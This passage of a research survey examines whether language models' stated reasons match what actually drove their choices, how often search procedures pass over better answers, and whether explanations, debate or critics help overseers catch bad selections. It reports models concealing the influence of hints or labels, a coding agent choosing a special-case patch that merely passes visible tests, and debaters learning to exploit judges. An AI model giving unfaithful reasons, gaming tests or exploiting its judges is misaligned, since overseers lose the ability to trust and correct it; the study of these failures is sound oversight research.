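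On factual answers with date labels, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when that response was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old", yet its stated reasons never included the date. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and its reasons never included the date either. If the label changes a judge's verdict in only some cases, the judge's reasons need not include it every time, but they should include it in those cases.

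Two models did better on the factual answers, where Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3-235B in 57%. On creative writing they mentioned it 0% and 5% of the time, though the labels still moved their verdicts by about 30 points. An overseer therefore can't assume a judge that reports its reasons on one kind of task will do so on another.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open judge models compare two paraphrases of the same summary, so the right verdict was usually a tie. When the judges gave a verdict followed by a short explanation, they almost always picked a winner and justified the choice. An evaluator that has to choose between two equally good branches may do the same, and report a defect that the losing branch doesn't have.

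The proposed remedy reverses the order. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations, and cannot change them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone and ranks them last. Judges working this way recognised 82% to 94% of the ties. When told that the labels they had seen were wrong, they changed their verdict 5% to 22% of the time, compared with 76% to 85% for the ordinary judges.

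Judges that reasoned through the same criteria first, but without fixed notes, were swayed even more easily than ordinary judges when one summary was padded with extra words or written more confidently, so reasoning first was not enough by itself to prevent these biases. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no confidence intervals. A label can also bias notes written before a verdict, because the judge has already seen the label.

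### Reasons that appear only in the hidden reasoning

A reasoning model may write down the real cause where the user doesn't see it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave twelve open reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

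| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The share that appeared only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also depended on the hint. Models often cited the professor openly but were less likely to mention in the answer that they had used leaked information.

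Searching for hint-related words is a crude method. Some of the search terms, such as "source" and "evaluation", are common words that can appear by accident, especially in the reasoning, which is much longer than the answer. A match also does not show that the model presented the hint as its reason. Still, GPT-OSS-120B used a hint-related word in the reasoning in 93% of its 819 cases and in none of its answers, a difference that is hard to explain by length alone.

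DeepSeek-R1 was one of the more open models in this test, disclosing the influence only in its reasoning in 23.7% of cases, but it rarely gave the inserted reasons in the experiment by Hao and colleagues. Its openness seems to depend on the kind of influence and on how the experimenter looks for it. A reason that appears only in the reasoning is effectively missing for customers who receive only a summary of that reasoning, or none of it.

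### Evidence that models can report their reasons

All these tests look for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how useful explanations are on average. If an explanation states a model's real criteria, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other language models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

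$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is $0.09/0.30$, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%.

An explanation could help simply because it is a sensible account of the case that anyone could have written. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. However, the other models' explanations still provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

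In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It rejected swerving, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the genders so that swerving would kill the men.

Such moral dilemmas gave the lowest gain of the seven sets of cases, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. They were also the only set in which the model chose between two courses of action instead of classifying one person. The low gain may reflect the moral subject, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the average to rejected alternatives.

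*Self-Interpretability* (2025) compared the weights that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reported giving to each attribute in a decision with the weights their choices revealed. The correlations were 0.54 and 0.50. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the real weights. The researchers had trained new preferences into the models, so the models could not have produced accurate reports from general knowledge of what people prefer. Further training on examples of accurate reports improved the match. *LAMP* (2025) built a simple mathematical model from the factors a language model said it had used, and this model predicted how the language model's answers would shift when the case changed.

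These findings are compatible with the failures, because a model can describe its usual criteria fairly well and still give a false reason for a particular choice, especially when the cause was a label, a hint or chance. Accuracy on average therefore does not guarantee that an explanation of why B lost is right. Mayne and colleagues similarly note that their measure may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested models with no clear incentive to misreport.

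### Which models the tests cover

Of these experiments, only the one by Mayne and colleagues included the leading models of its time, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The commercial models Wu tested were smaller or older, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Most of the judges in the label experiments were even older. The fact-insertion, thought-insertion and hidden-reasoning results all come from open models.

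Faithfulness is hard to test partly because outsiders can't access the reasoning text of closed models, which is why Hao and colleagues left those models out. Tests that use hints also work only on models that are swayed by the hints. As models improve, fewer are swayed, so the tests yield less information even if the explanations are no more faithful. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

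### Making the decision fit the reason

Luo and colleagues change the decision to fit the explanation, rather than correcting the explanation, and their method needs no access to the model's internals. A second language model lists the facts in the question that the first model's explanation did not give as reasons, and deletes them. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation. If it had used a candidate's gender without mentioning it, the shortened question no longer includes that fact.

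On questions with a misleading hint, the method raised the correlation between the facts that the explanations cited as reasons and the facts that influenced the answers. It rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B. Telling the models to ignore the hint helped less, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.57 respectively. The method depends on the second model identifying the facts correctly and on the first model citing the same facts when it answers again.

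For the coding agent, the method would delete the test scores, because the agent's explanation did not mention them, and have the agent choose again using the reason it gave, the shared file. The agent might then choose A for that reason, which would make its explanation faithful to the new choice, but the overseer still could not learn from it why the search originally dropped B.

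## How often a search drops a better alternative

An overseer who can't rely on the model's reason for dropping B may still want to know how often such searches drop something better. Researchers can count this on tasks with an answer key by grading the attempts the search didn't choose. In recent studies, searches produced a correct answer but returned a wrong one on 1% to 43% of problems.

### Coverage, selection and final accuracy

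A search can fail in three ways: the generator never begins a good branch, the search begins one but prunes it, or the search finishes one but chooses another. The last two count as bad selections because a better option existed.

Suppose a search attempts 100 problems. It begins at least one good branch on 80 of them, a good branch survives pruning on 72, and the search chooses a correct answer on 60. Its final accuracy is

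$$\frac{80}{100}\times\frac{72}{80}\times\frac{60}{72} = \frac{60}{100}.$$

Of the 40 wrong answers, 20 come from the generator, 8 from pruning and 12 from the final choice.

Most published figures come from parallel attempts, which involve no pruning, so the formula shortens to

$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{selection accuracy}.$$

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one generated branch is correct. Selection accuracy is the share of those problems on which the search chooses a correct branch. Coverage minus final accuracy is the share of all problems on which the search passes over a correct branch. A final accuracy of 60% could therefore come from 60% coverage with perfect selection, or from 100% coverage with a search that passes over a correct branch on 40% of problems.

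Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, uses a different baseline, comparing the selector's choice with the first attempt. In one test, Qwen3.6-35B wrote five solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and a language model from the same family chose among them. Over 2,888 runs, the selector replaced 199 wrong first attempts with right ones and 98 right ones with wrong ones. The net gain was 3.5 percentage points, but a reader can't tell from that figure alone how many right first attempts the selector rejected.

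### Measured rates

In November 2026, Guan and Du tested a knockout tournament in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. The system generates several solutions and pairs them off. In each match, each evaluator compares the two solutions on one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the winner of the vote advances. The test used 93 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with 16 solutions per problem from GPT-5.2. The tournament passed over a correct solution on 1 problem (1.1%), while 53 problems (57.0%) had no correct solution to choose.

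The same model and method did much worse on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The tournament chose a wrong solution over a correct one on 12.7% of questions. On another 72.0%, none of the solutions was correct, so the tournament chose wrongly on nearly half of the questions where a correct solution was available.

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 four attempts at each of 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual reasoning. At least one attempt was correct on 60.5% of the questions, but the attempt that a verifier ranked highest was correct on only 49.8%. A single attempt was correct on 48.3%, so the verifier gained only 1.5 of the 12.2 percentage points available from the extra attempts.

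The table also includes results from two studies covered in more detail later in this section. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examines voting, and *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines coding systems that write their own tests and use them to select programs. The last column is the number of passed-over problems divided by the number of problems with at least one correct attempt.

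| Study | Model and task | Attempts | Selector | No correct attempt | Passed over a correct one | Share of covered problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Du | GPT-5.2, HMMT | 16 | Tournament | 57.0% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Guan and Du | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT | 16 | Tournament | 34.4% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Guan and Du | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HLE | 16 | Tournament | 34.3% | 13.7% | 21% |
| Guan and Du | GPT-5.2, HLE | 16 | Tournament | 72.0% | 12.7% | 45% |
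| Cao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, mixed questions | 4 | Verifier ranking | 39.5% | 10.7% | 18% |
| Hu | Qwen3.6-35B, LiveCodeBench | 5 | Public tests | 15.9% | 3.6% | 4% |
| Hu | Qwen3.6-35B, LiveCodeBench | 5 | Language model | 15.9% | 8.2% | 10% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval+ | 64 | Self-written tests | 9.5% | 4.7% | 5% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 256 | Vote | 12% | 43% | 49% |

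Having a model score its solutions more times doesn't close the gap between the accuracy of its choices and coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of its solutions is correct. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, November 2026), two open models generated 128 solutions per problem and repeatedly scored their own work. Accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage across six combinations of model and task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage when it chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks.

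Newer models also leave room for selection errors. Buvanesh and colleagues cite results on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of agent tasks. The share of tasks solved is 13.0 points higher for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Claude Fable 5.1 when a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, rather than being judged on one attempt. A perfect selector would gain that much, but the figures don't show how much a real one would.

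### Why the rates differ

How often a search passes over a correct solution depends heavily on the evaluator. Hu's study changed the evaluator and kept the attempts the same. Tests supplied with each problem judged 93% of the solutions correctly, and the system using them passed over a correct solution on 3.6% of runs. When it used tests written by the model, which judged only 53% correctly, that rate rose to 9.0%. On nearly two thirds of the runs, the system fell back on the first attempt because no solution passed a self-written test or the model had written no tests.

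Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, also changed only the selector. For a very small model combining numbers to reach a target, selection accuracy was 75.3% with a majority vote and 96.9% with a trained verifier. Ordinary code can check such arithmetic exactly, so the result is better evidence that selectors differ in accuracy than that this task needs a trained verifier.

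The rate also depends on how often the attempts differ. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Hu found that all five attempts gave the same answer 88% of the time. Only 18 of 594 runs had a wrong first attempt and a correct alternative. A language-model selector picked a correct alternative in 5 of those runs but replaced 15 correct first attempts with wrong answers, so always keeping the first attempt would have produced more correct answers.

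How often a search drops a correct solution also depends on how many of its attempts are correct. On HMMT, Guan and Du's evaluators preferred the correct solution in 82.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect solution from GPT-5.2. If only one of 16 solutions is correct, it must win four such matches, which has probability $0.829^4 \approx 0.47$ if the matches are independent. The tournament did far better than that because most problems with any correct solution had several.

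Small samples add uncertainty. One miss among the 40 HMMT problems with a correct GPT-5.2 solution is compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.1% and 13%. Coverage can also overstate the generator's ability on multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess counts as a correct attempt. If the evaluator rejected such a guess for its poor reasoning, that would count as a miss.

### Good branches pruned early

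Wrongful pruning is harder to measure, because someone has to finish the pruned branches or compute whether they could have succeeded. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, use the false-prune rate $\alpha$, the probability that a check discards a branch that could still succeed. If a good branch faces $m$ independent checks, it survives all of them with probability

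$$(1-\alpha)^m.$$

If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly pruning a good branch, the branch survives 20 checks only 67% of the time. But if the search starts three good branches and their chances of survival are independent, it loses all three only about 4% of the time. A search can therefore prune many good branches without losing much accuracy.

This may be why pruning often looks harmless. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) tested a beam search that scores each new step after its first few tokens and immediately drops weak candidates. Accuracy stayed similar or improved, with much less computation. These results are a good reason to use the method, but they don't show that the dropped branches were bad.

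Buvanesh and colleagues ran a search that dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of unfinished solutions every 2,048 tokens, up to four times, so 128 starting solutions would shrink to 41 if none finished early. Scoring each unfinished solution three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points. This is indirect evidence that the search had dropped some good solutions when it relied on a single score.

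Phua and colleagues identified one reason that small models trained on records of puzzle-solving programs wrongly prune alternatives. Whether to continue or backtrack should depend only on the current position, but the models' decisions also depended on the route that led there. Blocking access to earlier decisions made the models treat identical positions the same way. The study suggests that language models searching over their own reasoning may have the same problem, but it did not test such models.

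Li and colleagues found that dropping a good idea within a single chain of thought rarely led to a wrong answer. But when the model committed to an answer that contradicted the task or its own established results, the odds of a wrong final answer were about ten times as high as in other chains of the same length on the same task. In the Game of 24, chains that failed typically ended with an answer built on an invalid step, even though the model had already found a correct solution.

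The earlier estimate in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, that most wrong responses contain a correct idea, should be read with more caution because it relied on language models to judge the ideas, and they were right about 82% of the time.

### What causes bad selections

A vote can be wrong however many attempts it includes if the model repeats one mistake more often than it gives the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. A set of 100 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer, but the vote will choose it only about 11% of the time, even though a single attempt is right 30% of the time.

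Bay and Yearick prove that, as attempts increase, voting accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. In their data from a small Llama model, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose to 88% over 256 attempts, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64. The right answer can win the vote without a majority if the wrong answers are scattered. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where this happened.

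The attempts agreed on wrong answers because the model tended to make the same mistake on the same problem. Bay and Yearick found that the attempts had almost no influence on one another. Across five separate sessions, the model's success rate on a given problem varied little more than it would by chance.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Their formula for the equivalent number of independent votes gives

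$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

**Consistent misjudgement.** An evaluator can also repeat its mistakes. For a correct solution and a wrong one, let $p$ be the probability that the evaluator scores the wrong one at least as high. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Averaging repeated scores pushes $p$ towards 0 if the correct solution scores higher on average, and towards 1 if the wrong one does. Extra scoring, like extra rollouts, therefore removes noise but can make a consistent mistake more certain. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, as the amount of scoring keeps growing, this kind of bias would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

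In one of the paper's examples, a question asked for the smallest product of three positive numbers. Of 128 solutions, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, and 67 gave 576 because they assumed that each number was greater than 1. The evaluator gave one of these wrong solutions 10 points in 19 of 20 trials when it scored the solution alone, but 1 or 2 points in 17 of 20 trials when it scored the solution alongside three random others. In one such trial, the evaluator checked the assumption because another solution gave 1/576.

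A different evaluator can help too. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen3.5-4B's solutions, accuracy on programming problems rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. A model's confidence in its own attempts is less useful for choosing among them. Cao and colleagues found that confidence varied between problems but often barely differed between attempts at the same problem, so it was more useful for deciding when to try again.

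The order in which an evaluator sees two solutions can change its verdict. In Guan and Du's tests, GPT-5-mini preferred the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions to HMMT problems only 35% of the time, but it preferred the first of two Qwen3-8B solutions to the same problems 68% of the time. The tournament removes this systematic preference by having the evaluator judge each pair in both orders, but it picks the winner at random when the two verdicts conflict.

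In a knockout, whether a correct solution survives also depends on the draw, because it can lose an early match that it would not have faced in another bracket. When Guan and Du drew five random brackets for the same eight GPT-5.2 solutions per problem, the number of correct HMMT answers ranged from 34 to 38 out of 93. They also traced some failures to narrow votes among the evaluators.

The more candidates a search considers, the more likely it is to find one that the evaluator overrates. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of being a wrong solution that outscores every right one. Such a solution turns up in 4% of searches with four attempts and in 72% of searches with 128. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern on school mathematics problems, where best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew.

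Tree search has the same weakness at every step, because it also uses the scores to choose which branches to extend. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) proposes treating each score as uncertain and choosing branches that would still look good if the scores were somewhat wrong.

**A shared false premise.** He et al. added a misleading sentence to programming tasks, for instance one implying that a list was sorted, without changing what the program had to do. They had the same kinds of model write 64 programs and the tests for choosing among them. In one case, a program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. The tests contained no list that broke this pattern, so the program scored well and the selector chose it over a better one that checked every number.

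Across eleven combinations of model and task, the selector passed over a correct program on 4% to 21% of tasks with the original descriptions and on 8% to 26% with the false premise. The models are old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their age. Removing the premise from only the test-writing instructions reduced the error, which is good evidence that the tests caused part of it.

More tests from the same source barely helped. For one model, they raised accuracy under the false premise from 77.0% to 78.0%. A separate robustness check that didn't rely on the premise raised it to 81.8%. A correct program was available on 89.9% of tasks, so even with the separate check, correct programs went unused on 8.1% of tasks.

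### A mistaken choice or the wrong objective

The coding agent made a different kind of error when it chose step A, the special case. If many more rollouts confirmed that A passes the visible tests more often than B, the choice would be correct by the score the agent was built to maximise, but A would still be the worse repair.

Let $r$ be the standard used for grading and $u$ be how good a branch is by the overseer's standard. If the search chooses $x$ over an available alternative $y$, then:

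- the choice is mistaken if $r(x) < r(y)$;
- the search has maximised the wrong objective if no available branch has a higher $r$ than $x$, but $u(x) < u(y)$.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) draws a related distinction between the true value of a partial solution and the reward model's estimate of it. The search can maximise only the estimate, so errors in the estimate lead to mistaken choices. The paper's true reward requires valid reasoning as well as a correct answer, so a benchmark that checks only final answers uses a weaker standard.

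An accuracy benchmark can detect only mistaken choices, because its answer key defines what counts as a good result. Suppose the agent writes both a special case and a real repair for each of 100 faulty programs, and both always pass the visible tests. It chooses the special case 50 times. Coverage, selection accuracy and final accuracy are all 100% if the benchmark grades with the visible tests, but half the choices are bad by the overseer's standard. Estimating the visible-test score more accurately would not help, because every choice already passes those tests.

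Hidden tests can expose some of these cases. If the tests include new inputs, the special case fails and the benchmark counts it as a bad selection. The tests bring $r$ closer to $u$, but the benchmark still doesn't count any defect they don't check.

Sometimes people also disagree about which branch is better. Guan and Du added an evaluator that favoured short solutions, and they gave its vote extra weight. The tournament generated no new mathematics solutions, but the ones it chose were 8% to 16% shorter on average, with at most three fewer correct answers in any setting. A similar preference for aggressive chess moves increased the number of checks and captures by 36% to 42%. Guan and Du excluded the task of finding the best chess move from their count of selection failures, because its moves are better or worse rather than simply right or wrong.

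## Whether explanations help overseers catch bad selections

One argument for explaining rejections is that it would help overseers notice when a search has passed over a better alternative. This could be tested by measuring whether overseers who see why the alternatives were rejected catch more bad selections, without raising more false alarms, than overseers who see only the chosen answer or only the raw branches.

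### What the claim requires

Let $H$ be the share of bad selections that an overseer rejects, and $F$ the share of good selections that they reject by mistake. An overseer can raise $H$ just by rejecting more of everything, so researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of how well a person tells good from bad:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A $d'$ of 0 means the overseer rejects good and bad selections equally often. An overseer who rejects 69% of bad selections and 31% of good ones has a $d'$ of about 1.

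False alarms matter because most selections are usually good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 selections are bad, and an overseer rejects 40% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. The overseer then catches 20 bad selections but also rejects 190 good ones.

The planning studies in earlier sections mostly measured outcomes such as satisfaction, ratings of helpfulness, or the score people reached when making their own plans, rather than whether people caught bad selections. In the closest study, people judged whether a robot's routes were optimal, but there was no group without explanations. Ratings are a poor substitute for $H$ and $F$, since people rated a deliberately deceptive explanation of a puzzle move as more useful than honest statistics.

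Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict what a system will do next. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. When the model explained how it summarised news, 81% to 89% of the details that the explanation would lead readers to expect appeared in its summary of a new article. For medical suggestions, the figure was only 51% to 59%. Even an overseer who predicts well may miss a bad selection. For example, they could correctly predict that the coding agent will choose whichever step passes the most visible tests, and still not notice that step A is a special case.

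### Explanations of a single recommendation

The closest experiments deliberately give people AI advice that is sometimes wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time. All participants saw the combined verdict, either alone or with the two separate verdicts, a written explanation, or both.

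Explanations made people accept correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%. They did not help people reject wrong advice, which people did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The separate verdicts made people accept both correct and wrong advice more often, and they rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time instead of 41.9%. Participants were swayed when the two verdicts agreed, although agreement was uninformative by design. An overseer who learns that most branches reached the same answer could be swayed in the same way when the branches share a mistake.

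Accuracy still rose, from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest, because most of the advice was right and people followed more of it. Accepting all the advice would have scored 75%, higher than any group. Judged by accuracy alone, the fuller displays would look successful, even though people caught fewer errors with them.

Explanations can also discourage people from looking at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people assessed eight factual claims with an AI system that was wrong about half of them. They used its wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the system's uncertainty. These differences were not significant, but people without an explanation opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% for the other groups. Similarly, an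 overseer who reads a plausible reason for rejecting step B may not open B's patch.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated an AI assistant's evidence from its verdict. Ten groups checked the accuracy of AI-written sentences, and nine of the groups saw different parts of the assistant's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

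Unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Of the displays tested, only search results with quoted evidence significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. With this display, accuracy was higher than unaided when the assistant's verdict, which raters did not see, was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and was no lower when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this danger, in which a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation always defers to the assistant.

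When Jain and colleagues repeated the test with raters who had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy.

### Contrastive explanations

None of those displays named a foil. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that did. In the experiment, 628 people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's suggestion with an ordinary explanation, and others saw it with an explanation that contrasted it with a foil. The foil was the exercise that a model of human choices predicted people would pick, a random exercise, or the participant's own earlier choice.

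People learned the most from explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the predicted foil. On later questions without AI help, this group got 47% right, compared with 39% for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for people who never had AI help. But the contrasts did little to stop people from following bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time with either the predicted foil or an ordinary explanation, 54% with a random foil and 59% when the foil was their own choice.

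The predicted foil could hardly have helped in those cases. The researchers built the AI's errors from the most likely human mistake and used the second most likely as the foil, so the explanation compared two wrong answers. This doesn't explain the results for the group whose own choices served as foils, since some of those choices could have been right. These participants had a definite alternative in mind and still followed wrong advice as often as the others.

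### Evidence for and against every option

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed that decision aids should stop making a single recommendation and instead present evidence for and against several options, leaving the choice to the person. He called this evaluative AI. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts evaluative AI with the usual "recommend and defend" approach, in which the paper includes answers to "Why A instead of B?". *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, proposes building evaluative AI on computational argumentation, which represents competing arguments formally. It also suggests that several models could contribute evidence and deliberate together.

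*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test. In it, 302 people judged whether the price of each of twelve houses was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about six of the houses.

- With a recommendation and the evidence behind it, people made the same choice as the AI in 73.9% of the cases where it was wrong, and departed from it in 17.8% of the cases where it was right.
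- With only the evidence behind the hidden recommendation, the figures were 54.2% and 41.3%.
- With evidence for and against all three prices and no recommendation, they were 53.3% and 24.4%.

Hiding the recommendation was therefore enough to make people repeat fewer of the AI's errors, but it also made them reject much more of what the AI got right. Evidence about the other options removed most of this increase in mistaken rejections, but it could also mislead people. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured a medium price, and every participant in a follow-up study who saw it chose medium.

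A second test found no benefit. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) had 375 people estimate how likely it was that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group could click to see evidence for and against. Its average error score was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The differences among the five groups were not significant. Only 57 of the 91 people who had to click for the evidence did so in every round, whereas Le and colleagues displayed it automatically. The model was also not much better at the task than the participants, so its evidence could help them less.

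The table shows $d'$ calculated from the average rates in four of the studies. The tasks differ too much to compare $d'$ between studies, so only the change within each study is informative.

| Study | What people saw | Rejected when AI was wrong ($H$) | Rejected when AI was right ($F$) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Verdict only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.3 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Verdict, separate verdicts and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.4 |
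| *Show me the evidence* | Verdict, certainty and optional evidence | 64.5% | 27.2% | 1.0 |
| *Show me the evidence* | The same with an explanation of the verdict | 60.5% | 23.9% | 1.0 |
| Le and colleagues | Recommendation and its evidence | 26.1% | 17.8% | 0.3 |
| Le and colleagues | Evidence for every option, no recommendation | 46.7% | 24.4% | 0.6 |
| Jain and colleagues | No AI help | 61.5% | 28.7% | 0.9 |
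| Jain and colleagues | Search results and evidence, no verdict | 64.0% | 20.7% | 1.2 |

Explaining a verdict barely changed how well people could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but showing them evidence without a verdict helped in both studies that tried it. This favours showing the coding agent's overseer what patches A and B do rather than the agent's case for A.

### Debate and critics

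In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In a search, one model would defend the chosen branch and an opponent would argue for a rejected one. Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. A model that defends its own selection is in much the same position.

People usually judge better after a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports earlier evidence, from experiments with language models, that judges agree more with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. If that holds for search, a more capable model could be better at defending its bad selections.

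The most recent human study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar science and technology, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which makes its gain less impressive. The percentages imply a group of 92, so the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%. The study is therefore good evidence that debate moved people away from mistaken beliefs, but weaker evidence that it left them able to identify the truth. Combining several people's votes after the debate raised accuracy to 62.5%, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight.

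Debate was less useful in Jain and colleagues' study, where one group of raters saw two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters, and the researchers suspect the raters ignored both outputs. Carro and colleagues also cite findings that debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters have information the judge lacks.

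These experiments leave out the hardest part of overseeing a search, which is finding the better branch among the rejected ones. The researchers assigned one debater the true answer and the other the false one, so one of the judge's two options was always correct. In a real search, the opponent would have to choose which rejected branch to defend and might choose badly, or every branch might be wrong.

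A critic has the simpler task of pointing out flaws in one output. In Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that critiques other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. A critique could show the overseer that step A handles only one input. That is a good reason to distrust A, but the overseer also needs to see the alternative, B, to know that the search had something better.

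Training models to debate could reduce the problem at its source. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task, as step A does). Another study they cite found that debaters trained this way also learned to exploit the judge.

### AI systems as overseers

People can't check every search, so AI overseers will do much of the checking. Debate helps them less consistently than it helps people. In tests by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

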